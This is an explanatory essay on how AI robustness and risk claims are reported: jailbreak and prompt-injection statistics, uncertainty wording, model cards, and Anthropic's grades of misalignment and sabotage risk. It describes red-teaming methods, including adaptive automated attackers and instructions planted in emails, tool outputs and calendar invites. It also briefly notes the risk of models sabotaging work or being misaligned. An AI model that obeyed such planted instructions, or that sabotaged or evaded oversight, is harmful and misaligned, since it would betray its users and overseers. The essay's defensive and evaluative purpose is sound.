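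For a proper comparison, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the previous generation and tested it the same way. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or 0.019 per thousand. The new system's rate, one in 198,000 queries, is a little over a quarter of that. But a single discovery is weak evidence about a rate. If discoveries arrive independently, it is compatible with anything from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the older system's result. The counts alone therefore don't establish that the new system is better, though it probably is, and the red-teamers' one success against it took 30 hours.

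The unit had already begun to change before the claim reached NeuralTrust. Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, says the new system has "the lowest successful attack rate of any approach we've ever tested" and that an intermediate design "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half". The paper had counted vulnerabilities for both designs. For the intermediate one, it reported two in 226,000 queries, against the older system's 13 in 695,000. The announcement also reports one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts for the new system, so a careful reader could work out what 0.005 means, but a reader in a hurry would take it for an attack success rate because the text has just used that phrase.

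The refusal figures changed as well. The 2025 figure was an increase of 0.38 percentage points over a model without classifiers, and it was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues cite it as "a refusal rate of 0.38%". The two quantities may be close, since the classifiers cause the extra refusals, but Anthropic then used the older figure in a headline comparison, an 87% drop from 0.38% to the new system's 0.05%. The rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. Two intermediate designs in the same paper refused less than the final one. NeuralTrust's table then listed the new system's 0.05% as an increase again, "+0.05%".

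"None found" needs the same care in 2026 as in 2025. Nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. But in a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues describe universal jailbreaks as ones that consistently work on a majority of the questions, and the one high-risk vulnerability got answers to at least six of the eight. The number of universal jailbreaks found is therefore zero or one, depending on the definition. According to another footnote, participants in the bounty programme found no attack that got an intermediate design to answer every question, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools. It would be unwise to assume that the same could not happen with the final system.

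### Where exaggeration enters

Health researchers have measured how claims become exaggerated in retelling more systematically than anyone in AI. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and the news stories that followed. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that went beyond the article's, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about people based on research in animals.

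Between a third and two fifths of the press releases contained each kind, and the news tended to match the release:

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases | News, when the release exaggerated | News, when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues found no significant sign that exaggerated releases got more coverage, so the universities seem to have gained little by exaggerating. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the popular view that reporters distort scientists' careful work.

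The Constitutional Classifiers case fits this only in part. In 2025, journalists merged the two versions even though Anthropic's post had kept them separate. In 2026, the confusion over units began in Anthropic's announcement, and NeuralTrust made it worse. A careful press release can prevent some distortions but not all.

Readers increasingly learn about research from AI-written summaries, which add another retelling. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a summary as over-general if, for example, it turned a result about the people in a study into a statement about people in general, or changed "was effective" to "is effective". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation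 were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people (odds ratio 4.85, 95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Most of the models over-generalised even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

Those models are old now, and the rates may be quite different for the models of late 2026. Neither study covered robustness claims. But Peters and Chin-Yee describe the same change of tense that marketing made when it turned "disregarded 988 of these 1,000" into "blocks 98.8%". A developer can easily check for it by asking a few current models to summarise the claim and seeing which limits the summaries keep.

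### Honest loss or motivated inflation

Some of these distortions are accidents, as when someone has to summarize a fifty-page paper in six hundred words by the afternoon and details get lost. Others may benefit the person who makes them. Both kinds can produce identical sentences, so the wording of a single claim is rarely enough to tell the two apart.

Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, gives each possible match a similarity score and reports those above a threshold the customer chooses. A lower threshold produces more matches, including more false ones. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union compared photographs of members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs at the default threshold of 80%, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for pictures of objects such as hot dogs and chairs, and that it advised police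 customers to use at least 95%. Within days, an Amazon executive was recommending 99%. In January 2019 Gizmodo reported that a sheriff's office in Oregon, which Amazon had publicised as a customer, neither set nor used a threshold.

Amazon was right that a higher threshold would have removed many of the false matches, and critics who leave out the threshold used in the test are also dropping a qualifier. But the company sold the product with one threshold and defended it with another, and the higher threshold of 99% became prominent only after the criticism. If police forces were using the default, or no threshold at all, a defence based on 99% didn't apply to the product as they used it.

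Several kinds of evidence could distinguish careless errors from motivated ones. The most useful is probably the direction of the errors over many retellings. Careless writers should sometimes understate a result, as TechRadar did, while motivated writers should tend to err in their own interest. Dated documents also help. Written advice from Amazon to police customers before July 2018 recommending 95% or 99% would count strongly for the company, and the absence of such advice would count against it. A writer's response to correction is also evidence, because a careless writer has no reason to leave an error in place once someone points it out.

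NeuralTrust may have written "a jailbreak success rate of 0.005 per thousand queries" because it misread its source. The company was copying a figure from an announcement that was easy to misread, and its slip from 99.9995% to 99.995% made the defence look weaker, which suggests carelessness. Lack of space doesn't explain the choice, since the accurate wording, "One serious jailbreak method in 198,000 attempts", is about as long.

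Another of NeuralTrust's errors better suits its commercial interests. On its page, the company warns that two kinds of attack "persist in production", then offers its own products against them. Cunningham and colleagues had found those attacks in the previous generation and designed the new system to counter them. They don't claim to have eliminated the attacks, so the warning may still be right, but their paper doesn't support it as a finding about the new system. One such error isn't enough to establish a motive, but motive is largely irrelevant under US consumer protection law, since an advertisement can be deceptive even if nobody meant to deceive.

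The mail assistant's developer can at least make its case easy to judge by keeping dated drafts of each claim and noting which results the writer had seen. If the marketing department had seen only the fixed test when it wrote "blocks 98.8% of attacks", the slogan was careless. If the same page also showed the 30 broken scenarios, it would be hard to believe that the department left them out by accident.

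## Putting uncertainty into words and numbers

The mail assistant's full claim contains three percentages, each with a 95% interval. Whoever shortens it has to decide whether to replace a number with a word such as "rarely", whether to keep the interval, whether to write 1.2% or 12 in 1,000, and whether to describe one email or a year of email. Psychologists have studied most of these choices, but seldom for claims about AI. Writers often drop the interval first, because many scientists and journalists assume that admitting uncertainty makes people trust them less.

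### What readers do with a range

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested that assumption in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third group instead saw a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7:

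| | Figure alone | Figure and range | Figure and vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Only the vague sentence had a statistically significant effect. It lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point.

The second experiment varied the amount of uncertainty. Some readers saw a range half as wide as the original, and others saw one twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. They seem to have noticed the range without being able to judge whether it was wide.

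The third experiment compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty in a mock news story about unemployment falling by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Trust in the number fell by about half a point when readers saw the range without the central figure, when they saw "±99,000" (with or without the word "estimated"), and when they read an explicit sentence about uncertainty. It didn't fall significantly when the range followed the central figure. The word "estimated" by itself didn't lower trust either, but it also didn't make readers think the figure was more uncertain than the bare number did. A developer who writes "an estimated 1.2%" without a range has therefore probably told readers nothing about the uncertainty.

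For the fourth experiment, van der Bles and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, recruited a nationally representative British sample and chose a more divisive subject, migration from the EU. Again, only the explicit sentence lowered trust in the number, from 3.90 to 3.28. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall, but they didn't react differently to the uncertainty.

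The last experiment ran in October 2019 in a real BBC News website article about a rise in unemployment. Readers saw the new rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. Those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain, but they trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as the other readers did.

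When the researchers pooled the first four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) and had almost no effect on trust in the source. The explicit sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. Neither ever raised trust significantly, so a developer shouldn't expect to gain trust by stating uncertainty.

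These results should reassure a developer who is afraid to publish an interval, but they give less reason to think readers will use it. A fall in unemployment that could be anywhere from 17,000 to 215,000 is a poor basis for any decision, so a reader who understood the range should have relied much less on the 116,000 estimate. Van der Bles and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain, and they recommend giving readers more context about the size of the uncertainty. For the mail assistant, the developer could add that the true rate might be nearly double the measured one.

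### Later and conflicting results

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the Covid pandemic. The text said that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. A sentence saying that the percentage could be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. The effects varied little between countries, although the range lowered trust more in South Korea.

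A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, compared the current number of daily deaths with a forecast for the following week. A range didn't significantly lower trust in either figure, while the vague sentence lowered trust in both. But people who saw the range rated the numbers as no more uncertain than people who saw the numbers alone did. Their trust may have held up because they paid little attention to the range.

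Other researchers have found that ranges do reduce trust. Kerr and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment on forecasts of Covid deaths, in which people who saw a range expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw one number. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* cites health studies suggesting that a range can reduce understanding and make the source less credible. But some studies of earthquake and climate projections found that admitting uncertainty increased trust. The effect seems to depend on the subject and on which question about trust is asked, so this research supports saying that ranges are usually harmless, but not that they always are. The evidence against the vague sentence is more consistent, at least when studies measure trust in the number.

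### Words for probabilities

A developer could use a word such as "likely" instead of a numerical range. Organisations that describe many uncertain findings often define such words in a table. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. However, definitions differ between organisations. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that "likely" means 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60% to 90% for NATO. "Very unlikely" means up to 10% for the IPCC but 5% to 20% in the US intelligence standard that Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) used in *Verbal probabilities*.

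Most readers don't know the tables. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues studied how people in 24 countries understood the IPCC's sentences. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC intended, and only 40% did so even when they also had the numbers.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews several studies by Budescu and colleagues and reports that people overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. People also disagree about what the same word means. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%.

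A robustness claim is most likely to need words for small probabilities. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "rare" to mean a risk of about 10% on average, with wide variation. European medicine leaflets use the same word for side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. If readers also take "rarely" to mean about 10%, "the assistant rarely obeys planted instructions" would make the fixed test's 1.2% sound several times worse than it was and the adaptive test's 30% sound much better.

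Writers still prefer words because they are easier to read and because sometimes there is no number to give. But a word is hard to prove wrong. If attackers broke into 5% of mailboxes next year, the mail assistant's developer could still call that rare. The developer has counts for both tests, so it has little excuse for reporting either result in words alone. Where a word is useful, the number should be in the same sentence, because few readers will look for a table at the back.

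### Percentages, counts and periods

"1.2%" and "12 in 1,000" are the same rate, but a count makes it easier to show what the rate is a share of. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails, 100 of which contain planted instructions. The assistant would obey about one of those 100. A user who had read 1.2% as a share of all the email could then see the mistake.

Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. They start with a whole group of cases and divide it, so the reader can see how common each kind of case is. Much of the research on them concerns medical tests. People are better at working out what a positive result means when they learn how many patients out of 1,000 have the disease and how many of those test positive than when they get the same facts as percentages. Many still get the answer wrong. Counts help mainly because the reader doesn't have to combine several percentages.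 Someone who reads a single attack success rate has nothing to combine, so there is less reason to expect that changing "1.2%" to "12 in 1,000" will help.

Counts can also mislead when their denominators differ. The assistant failed on 12 of 1,000 emails and in 30 of 100 scenarios. A hurried reader may compare 12 with 30 and conclude the second result was two or three times as bad, when the failure rate was 25 times as high. Rewriting the second result as 300 in 1,000 would solve this, but it would suggest that the red-teamers attacked 1,000 scenarios. Giving the real count with the percentage, as in "30 of 100 scenarios (30%)", is safer. The developer should also avoid "12 in every 1,000", which turns the test result into a prediction.

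A rate for one email may be of little use to someone who is deciding whether to keep the assistant for a year. The developer can convert it with the formula for repeated attempts, but the answer depends on how many hostile emails arrive:

| Hostile emails in a year | Chance that the assistant obeys at least one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6% |
| 50 | 45% |
| 200 | 91% |

These figures assume that emails are independent, leave out the uncertainty in the 1.2% itself, and don't apply to an attacker who adapts. Perhaps nobody at the company knows which row applies to a particular customer, so a developer who publishes only the 6% is choosing a unit and also assuming a level of exposure for that customer. It would be more honest to give the rate per hostile email and show at least two of the rows.

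### How Anthropic grades its risks

Developers' reports on catastrophic risk rely heavily on likelihood words with no stated probability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) goes through the main claims in the report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely" in its models. (Misalignment here roughly means that a model's internal processing is unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic set for it.) If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". For misalignment that is already known, or that appears only in particular contexts, it considers mitigation "likely".

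thezvi's account gives no numbers for any of the claims, which makes it hard to tell how far he and Anthropic disagree. He disputes the claim that harm from undetected misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated, because people can't easily mitigate something they haven't noticed, but he concedes that "somewhat likely" is "not that likely". He might agree with the claim if Anthropic meant 40%, but presumably not if it meant 70%.

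The overall grades have a similar problem. Anthropic's reports have described its models' risk as follows:

| Date of the report | Risk | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, overall | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | "Low" |

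The first wording comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI models, explains that Anthropic meant the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, but this explains one ungraded word with another. In April 2026, Anthropic kept the words "very low" while stating that the risk had risen, so the grade covered at least two levels of risk. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate for misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A reader can tell that Anthropic thinks the risk is increasing, which is valuable, but not whether it has risen by a tenth or tenfold.

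The August grade also combines the estimated risk with the company's uncertainty about that estimate, which a numerical range would show separately. According to thezvi, Anthropic's individual claims pointed to a "very low" risk, but the company chose "low" because it had become less sure of its assessment. With numbers, it could have kept its best estimate and raised the upper end of the range.

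Outsiders can still challenge a grade in words. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, which rated the catastrophic risk from automating AI research as "very low". METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, though later evidence about the model's limitations was more reassuring. METR could reach that view by examining the evidence, but it could not easily tell whether another evaluator who accepted "very low" had a different probability in mind or only used the phrase differently.

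Anthropic has a better reason than the mail assistant's developer to avoid numbers. It can't count catastrophes in a test, so a figure such as 0.3% would be a judgement that might look like a measurement. A percentage alone also wouldn't define "low", which describes expected harm and so depends on severity as well as probability. But people can give numbers and label them as judgements. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated the risks from AI under current trajectories, and gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Those numbers are opinions and may be badly wrong, but unlike "low", they cover a stated period and can be compared with other estimates.

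### Do these findings apply to attacks?

Experiments on unemployment and climate figures may well not apply to an attack success rate. The number of unemployed people in a past quarter is fixed, even if statisticians know it only roughly, and reading the estimate can't change it. An attacker who reads a robustness claim can find out which attacks failed and try something else. Van der Bles and colleagues themselves caution that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with than uncertainty about facts.

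The forecasts in Kerr and colleagues' second study partly answer this. Readers trusted a forecast with a range as much as one without, even though the number of deaths depended on what people did next. But nobody was trying to make the forecast fail, and the figures came from academic modellers, not from a company with a product to sell. The experiments can't show whether readers would be more suspicious of a company or give it more credit for admitting a weakness.

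A more serious difficulty is that these studies take the evidence behind a number as given and examine uncertainty about the number itself. Kerr and colleagues call this direct uncertainty and distinguish it from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence. The mail assistant's interval of 0.7% to 2.1% expresses direct uncertainty, but the main doubt about the 1.2% is indirect, because that figure comes from a fixed test. Giving a range could even add to the problem, because a reader may reasonably think the rate will stay between 0.7% and 2.1% whoever attacks.

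The developer can't calculate an interval for attacks that nobody has invented yet, so they need to describe that uncertainty in words. The research gives some reason to avoid a general remark that results may vary. From a specific sentence, such as "we did not test attackers who knew how the filter works", readers can at least see what the evidence doesn't cover. It may well lower their trust, which would be appropriate here.

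Experiments on statements about AI risk are beginning to appear. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied 500 American adults' attitudes to using chatbots for health information. One group saw only the usual disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes". The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. Those who read the cards had less trust, at 2.73 on a five-point scale against 3.13 for the disclaimer group. Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how chatbots produce such errors made no significant difference.

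The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who knew more about AI reported more confidence after reading the cards than similar people who saw only the disclaimer, but those with less taste for analytical thinking reported less confidence.

Zhou and colleagues measured how confident people felt, not whether they made good decisions, and the cards contained no attack success rates. So their experiment can't show whether "1.2%" works better than "rarely". It does suggest that a warning can make people more wary of a product without helping them decide what to use it for. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) finds that the "impact cards" researchers have designed for AI systems include little about uncertainty,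 and calls for more research on how people understand risks.

### Three ways to word the mail assistant's rate

> The assistant rarely obeys instructions planted in emails.

Readers will disagree about what "rarely" means, and many will probably imagine a rate well above 1.2%. They can't tell that the word is based on a test, or which test. The sentence would also be hard to disprove, which may appeal to the developer but should concern everyone else.

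> The assistant obeys about 1.2% of instructions planted in emails, though the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

This sentence is more precise and its caveat sounds honest, but it closely resembles the one that lowered trust most consistently in the experiments. The developer would lose some credibility, and readers still wouldn't know whether "somewhat higher" means 1.3% or 10%. The sentence is also a prediction, like marketing's slogan.

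> We sent the assistant 1,000 emails with planted instructions, using known attacks. It followed the instructions in 12 (1.2%, range 0.7% to 2.1%). When skilled attackers could try up to 20 times and adapt, they succeeded in 30 of 100 scenarios (30%, range 22% to 40%).

The figures with their ranges follow the format that did best in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments. The counts show what each percentage is a share of, and the percentages make the two results easy to compare. No experiment described here tested anything like the last sentence, and it will probably make some customers more wary of the assistant. But it has to stay, because without it readers could take 2.1% as the worst they should expect.

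## Writing the claim for engineers

An engineer who builds a product on someone else's model usually learns about its weaknesses from the developer's model card. She can use far more detail than a customer can. But she then adds her own tools, instructions and safeguards, and each change may mean that the published results no longer describe her system.

### Where the card came from

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. Their template had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" were the groups of people, instruments and conditions across which a model's performance might vary. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results reported separately for these factors because a model that analyses faces, for example, might be accurate on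 average but much less accurate for one group.

The model card template is older than today's chatbots and agents. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that it has no dedicated place for safety tests and doesn't require developers to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a scoring method. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) adds that model cards give too little information to companies that build the model into a larger system. It credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product. Still, the template's idea of factors suits attack tests, because an attack success rate can vary as much between environments as accuracy does between groups.

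### What a useful card contains

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports prompt injection results separately for each environment. The results in the first three rows below come from tests using an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The extra safeguards are probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

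| Test | Tries per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

An engineer needs the scenario counts as well as the percentages. Only two of the 2,800 computer-use attempts succeeded, but they broke two of the 14 scenarios. Anthropic gives no confidence intervals for these results, so the engineer has to calculate them. If the scenarios were a random sample of tasks, the 95% interval for 2 of 14 would be about 4% to 40%. For the browser result of 0 in 110, the upper limit would be about 2.7% by the rule of three. The scenarios were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

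The engineer also needs to know what advantages the attacker had. Gray Swan trained its coding attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, since real attackers seldom know the target's set-up and risk being detected with each attempt. The 56.87% is therefore best read as a stress-test result.

Other conditions can make a model look more robust than it is. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only 3.2% of the time, but a spending limit had cut that model's runs short. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at a fairly low rate of 8.4%, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. A mail agent with that weakness might leak no private data and still stop working when someone sends it a hostile email.

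It is easy to quote a refusal rate for harmless requests that was measured on a different configuration from the robustness results. In a test of Anthropic's coding tool, the model behind Fable 5.1 helped with 98.4% of requests that were sensitive but permitted. Anthropic ran this test without Fable 5.1's extra production safeguards, which include classifiers that deliberately block some harmless requests to leave what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The injection tests did include the blocking classifiers. An engineer who put the 98.4% beside the injection results would be describing a system nobody had tested. Some journalists made a similar mistake with the two versions of Constitutional Classifiers.

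Sometimes the stated configuration is wrong. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had let the model reason before answering, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic corrected its June 2026 card two days after publication, partly because several figures named Mythos instead of Fable. OpenAI also changed its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) within a week, expanding its account of the limitations and adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. An engineer should therefore record the date of the card she relied on.

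### How developers fill in their cards

In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently but often left out the sections on limitations and evaluation, which an engineer most needs for a robustness claim.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026. They found that 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. The second figure is probably too high, because the analysis searched for keywords such as "capabilities", "environment" and "availability", so a card that praised a model's coding capabilities could count. Many of the safety sections contained only general disclaimers, such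 as "may generate harmful content", and didn't describe a test. More popular models didn't have more detailed cards.

Engineers also have trouble finding the same information in different cards. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, counted 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards. Information about usage appeared under 97 of them. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that even the cards that guides recommend as examples mostly discuss bias and performance limits without fully assessing risk. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked 14 image and video generators and found no public card for several, including widely used products such as Midjourney and Grok Imagine, though it cautions that missing documentation doesn't prove safeguards are missing.

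The largest measurement comes from Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, who built a tool that collects published test results and covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. In 180 cases where the developer and an outsider had tested a model on the same benchmark, developers had supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders had supplied 16.6% of them.

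Missing settings matter because reported scores often differ. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on one knowledge test, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second score to compare.

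These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, so they don't measure how well developers document attack tests. The tool also depends on the leaderboards and shared records it collects from, and may count a setting as missing when it is deep in a long PDF. An engineer with time to search could perhaps find more than you would expect from the 96.5% figure.

### From the model to the product

The main mistake an engineer can make is to treat a result about a model as a result about her product. Dhar and colleagues distinguish the two in their criticism of FactSheets, an older format for documenting AI services. A service may combine several models, and a FactSheet covers matters such as customer workflows, data retention and monitoring. To describe the underlying model cleanly, Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to separate evidence about it from properties of the service around it. The engineer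 needs the same distinction because she will keep the model and replace the service.

Press coverage of Claude Opus 5 shows how easily a result for a model with safeguards can be mistaken for a result for the model alone. The Decoder reported that browser attacks on it had succeeded 0% of the time across 129 scenarios. The article limited the claim to Anthropic's own software, but its headline suggested that the model might have solved the problem. In the September card's browser test, attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios against Opus 5 without the extra safeguards and in none with them. An engineer who connects Opus 5 to a browser through her own software may have to supply the safeguards herself.

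Fable 5.1's coding results are harder to interpret because a cybersecurity classifier hands some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the answers in the test with the older attacker and about 64% in the test with the stronger one. Every successful attack in both coding tests came through an Opus 4.8 answer. None succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which numbered 369 in one test and 2,826 in the other.

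The classifier didn't sort the requests at random, and the ones it passed on may have carried the better attacks, so we can't conclude that Fable 5.1 alone is close to immune. But the 56.87% does depend heavily on how often the classifier steps in, and in the computer-use test it did so for only 10% of requests. An engineer whose product triggers the classifier more or less often than Gray Swan's scenarios did should expect a different rate, and she can't calculate that rate from the card.

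Adding a tool gives attackers another route in. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared injections hidden in a tool's output with those hidden in its description. In nearly half of the pairs of models, the model that was more robust on one route was less robust on the other. The experiment covered only these two routes and one main family of attacks, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Even so, an engineer who picks a model from a published ranking may pick the wrong one for her product. If she connects the mail assistant to a calendar, an attacker can hide instructions in an invitation, a route that neither of the developer's tests included.

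A change to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) can also affect robustness. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat app's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so an engineer who writes her own prompt can't assume the same improvement. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, alters the model itself. Chae and colleagues advise developers to retest safety after any fine-tuning, even when the changes seem minor. They offer no measurements of their own to support this advice, but a spot check takes little work compared with handling a failure that a customer has found.

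The developer may also replace the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the card for version 5.1. The new version is faster and cheaper, so engineers have good reasons to switch. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, warns that the model behaves differently from earlier ones and gives advice on instructions written for those models. Nobody should quote the 5.1 injection rates for a product that now runs on 5.2, whether to praise or criticise it.

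A product can be more robust than its model. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, and an approval step could stop a harmful message after an attack on the model had succeeded. So a model's attack success rate isn't the probability of a breach. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about the 3.77% average that OpenAI reported for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a share of attempts in test environments. Documentation of whole products is also becoming more common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents and has sections on their evaluation and safety.

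### Three proposals for better cards

Dhar and colleagues' EvalCards, which are separate from another group's Evaluation Cards, are short forms that tie each result to its benchmark, scoring method and prompt. The form also has a place for outside risk assessments, and its designers want developers to name a team that will respond to anyone who challenges a claim. They tried it on three models, using public documents. They found only one average across six safety datasets for OLMo 2, and no safety results for Qwen3-4B-Base or Gemini Flash 2.0. The empty cells are useful because a reader of the original documents might not notice what was missing. But the form has no column for the number of trials or the uncertainty interval, and Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that it helps readers.

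Evaluation Cards add automatic warnings. The tool traces each score to a particular part of a benchmark, lists missing settings, and flags disagreements between organisations. It also presents the same record in two ways, so an engineer can see which settings are missing, while an official reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The mail assistant's developer is trying something similar by writing several versions of one claim.

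Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may treat a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation, when it measures only how well they documented it. For this reason, their tool awards no grades or pass marks, but they concede they can't fully prevent the misreading. The mail assistant's developer could fill in every field for the fixed test and never mention the adaptive test.

Chae and colleagues designed their safety card for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It adds a record of which other models supplied training data or feedback, since a model may inherit their refusal behavior. It also adds a notice that the results apply only to the release the developer tested, and that anyone who modifies the model has to update the card. The mail assistant's card needs the same notice because the engineer who buys the assistant will almost certainly modify it.

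The template is weaker on reporting results. Numerical benchmarks are optional, and developers can tick boxes such as "Resists role-play jailbreaks". A tick doesn't show who attacked, how often, or with what success. Developers who fill in the template's lines for the test set and success rate hardly need the boxes.

### What attackers can learn from a card

The same template has an entry for the most effective way to bypass a model's safeguards. Publishing it could help engineers test their own defences, but also spare attackers the research. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. However, anyone with a copy can experiment on it privately for as long as they like, so secrecy may not delay a capable attacker for long. The developer of a hosted service can fix a weakness first and describe it afterwards.

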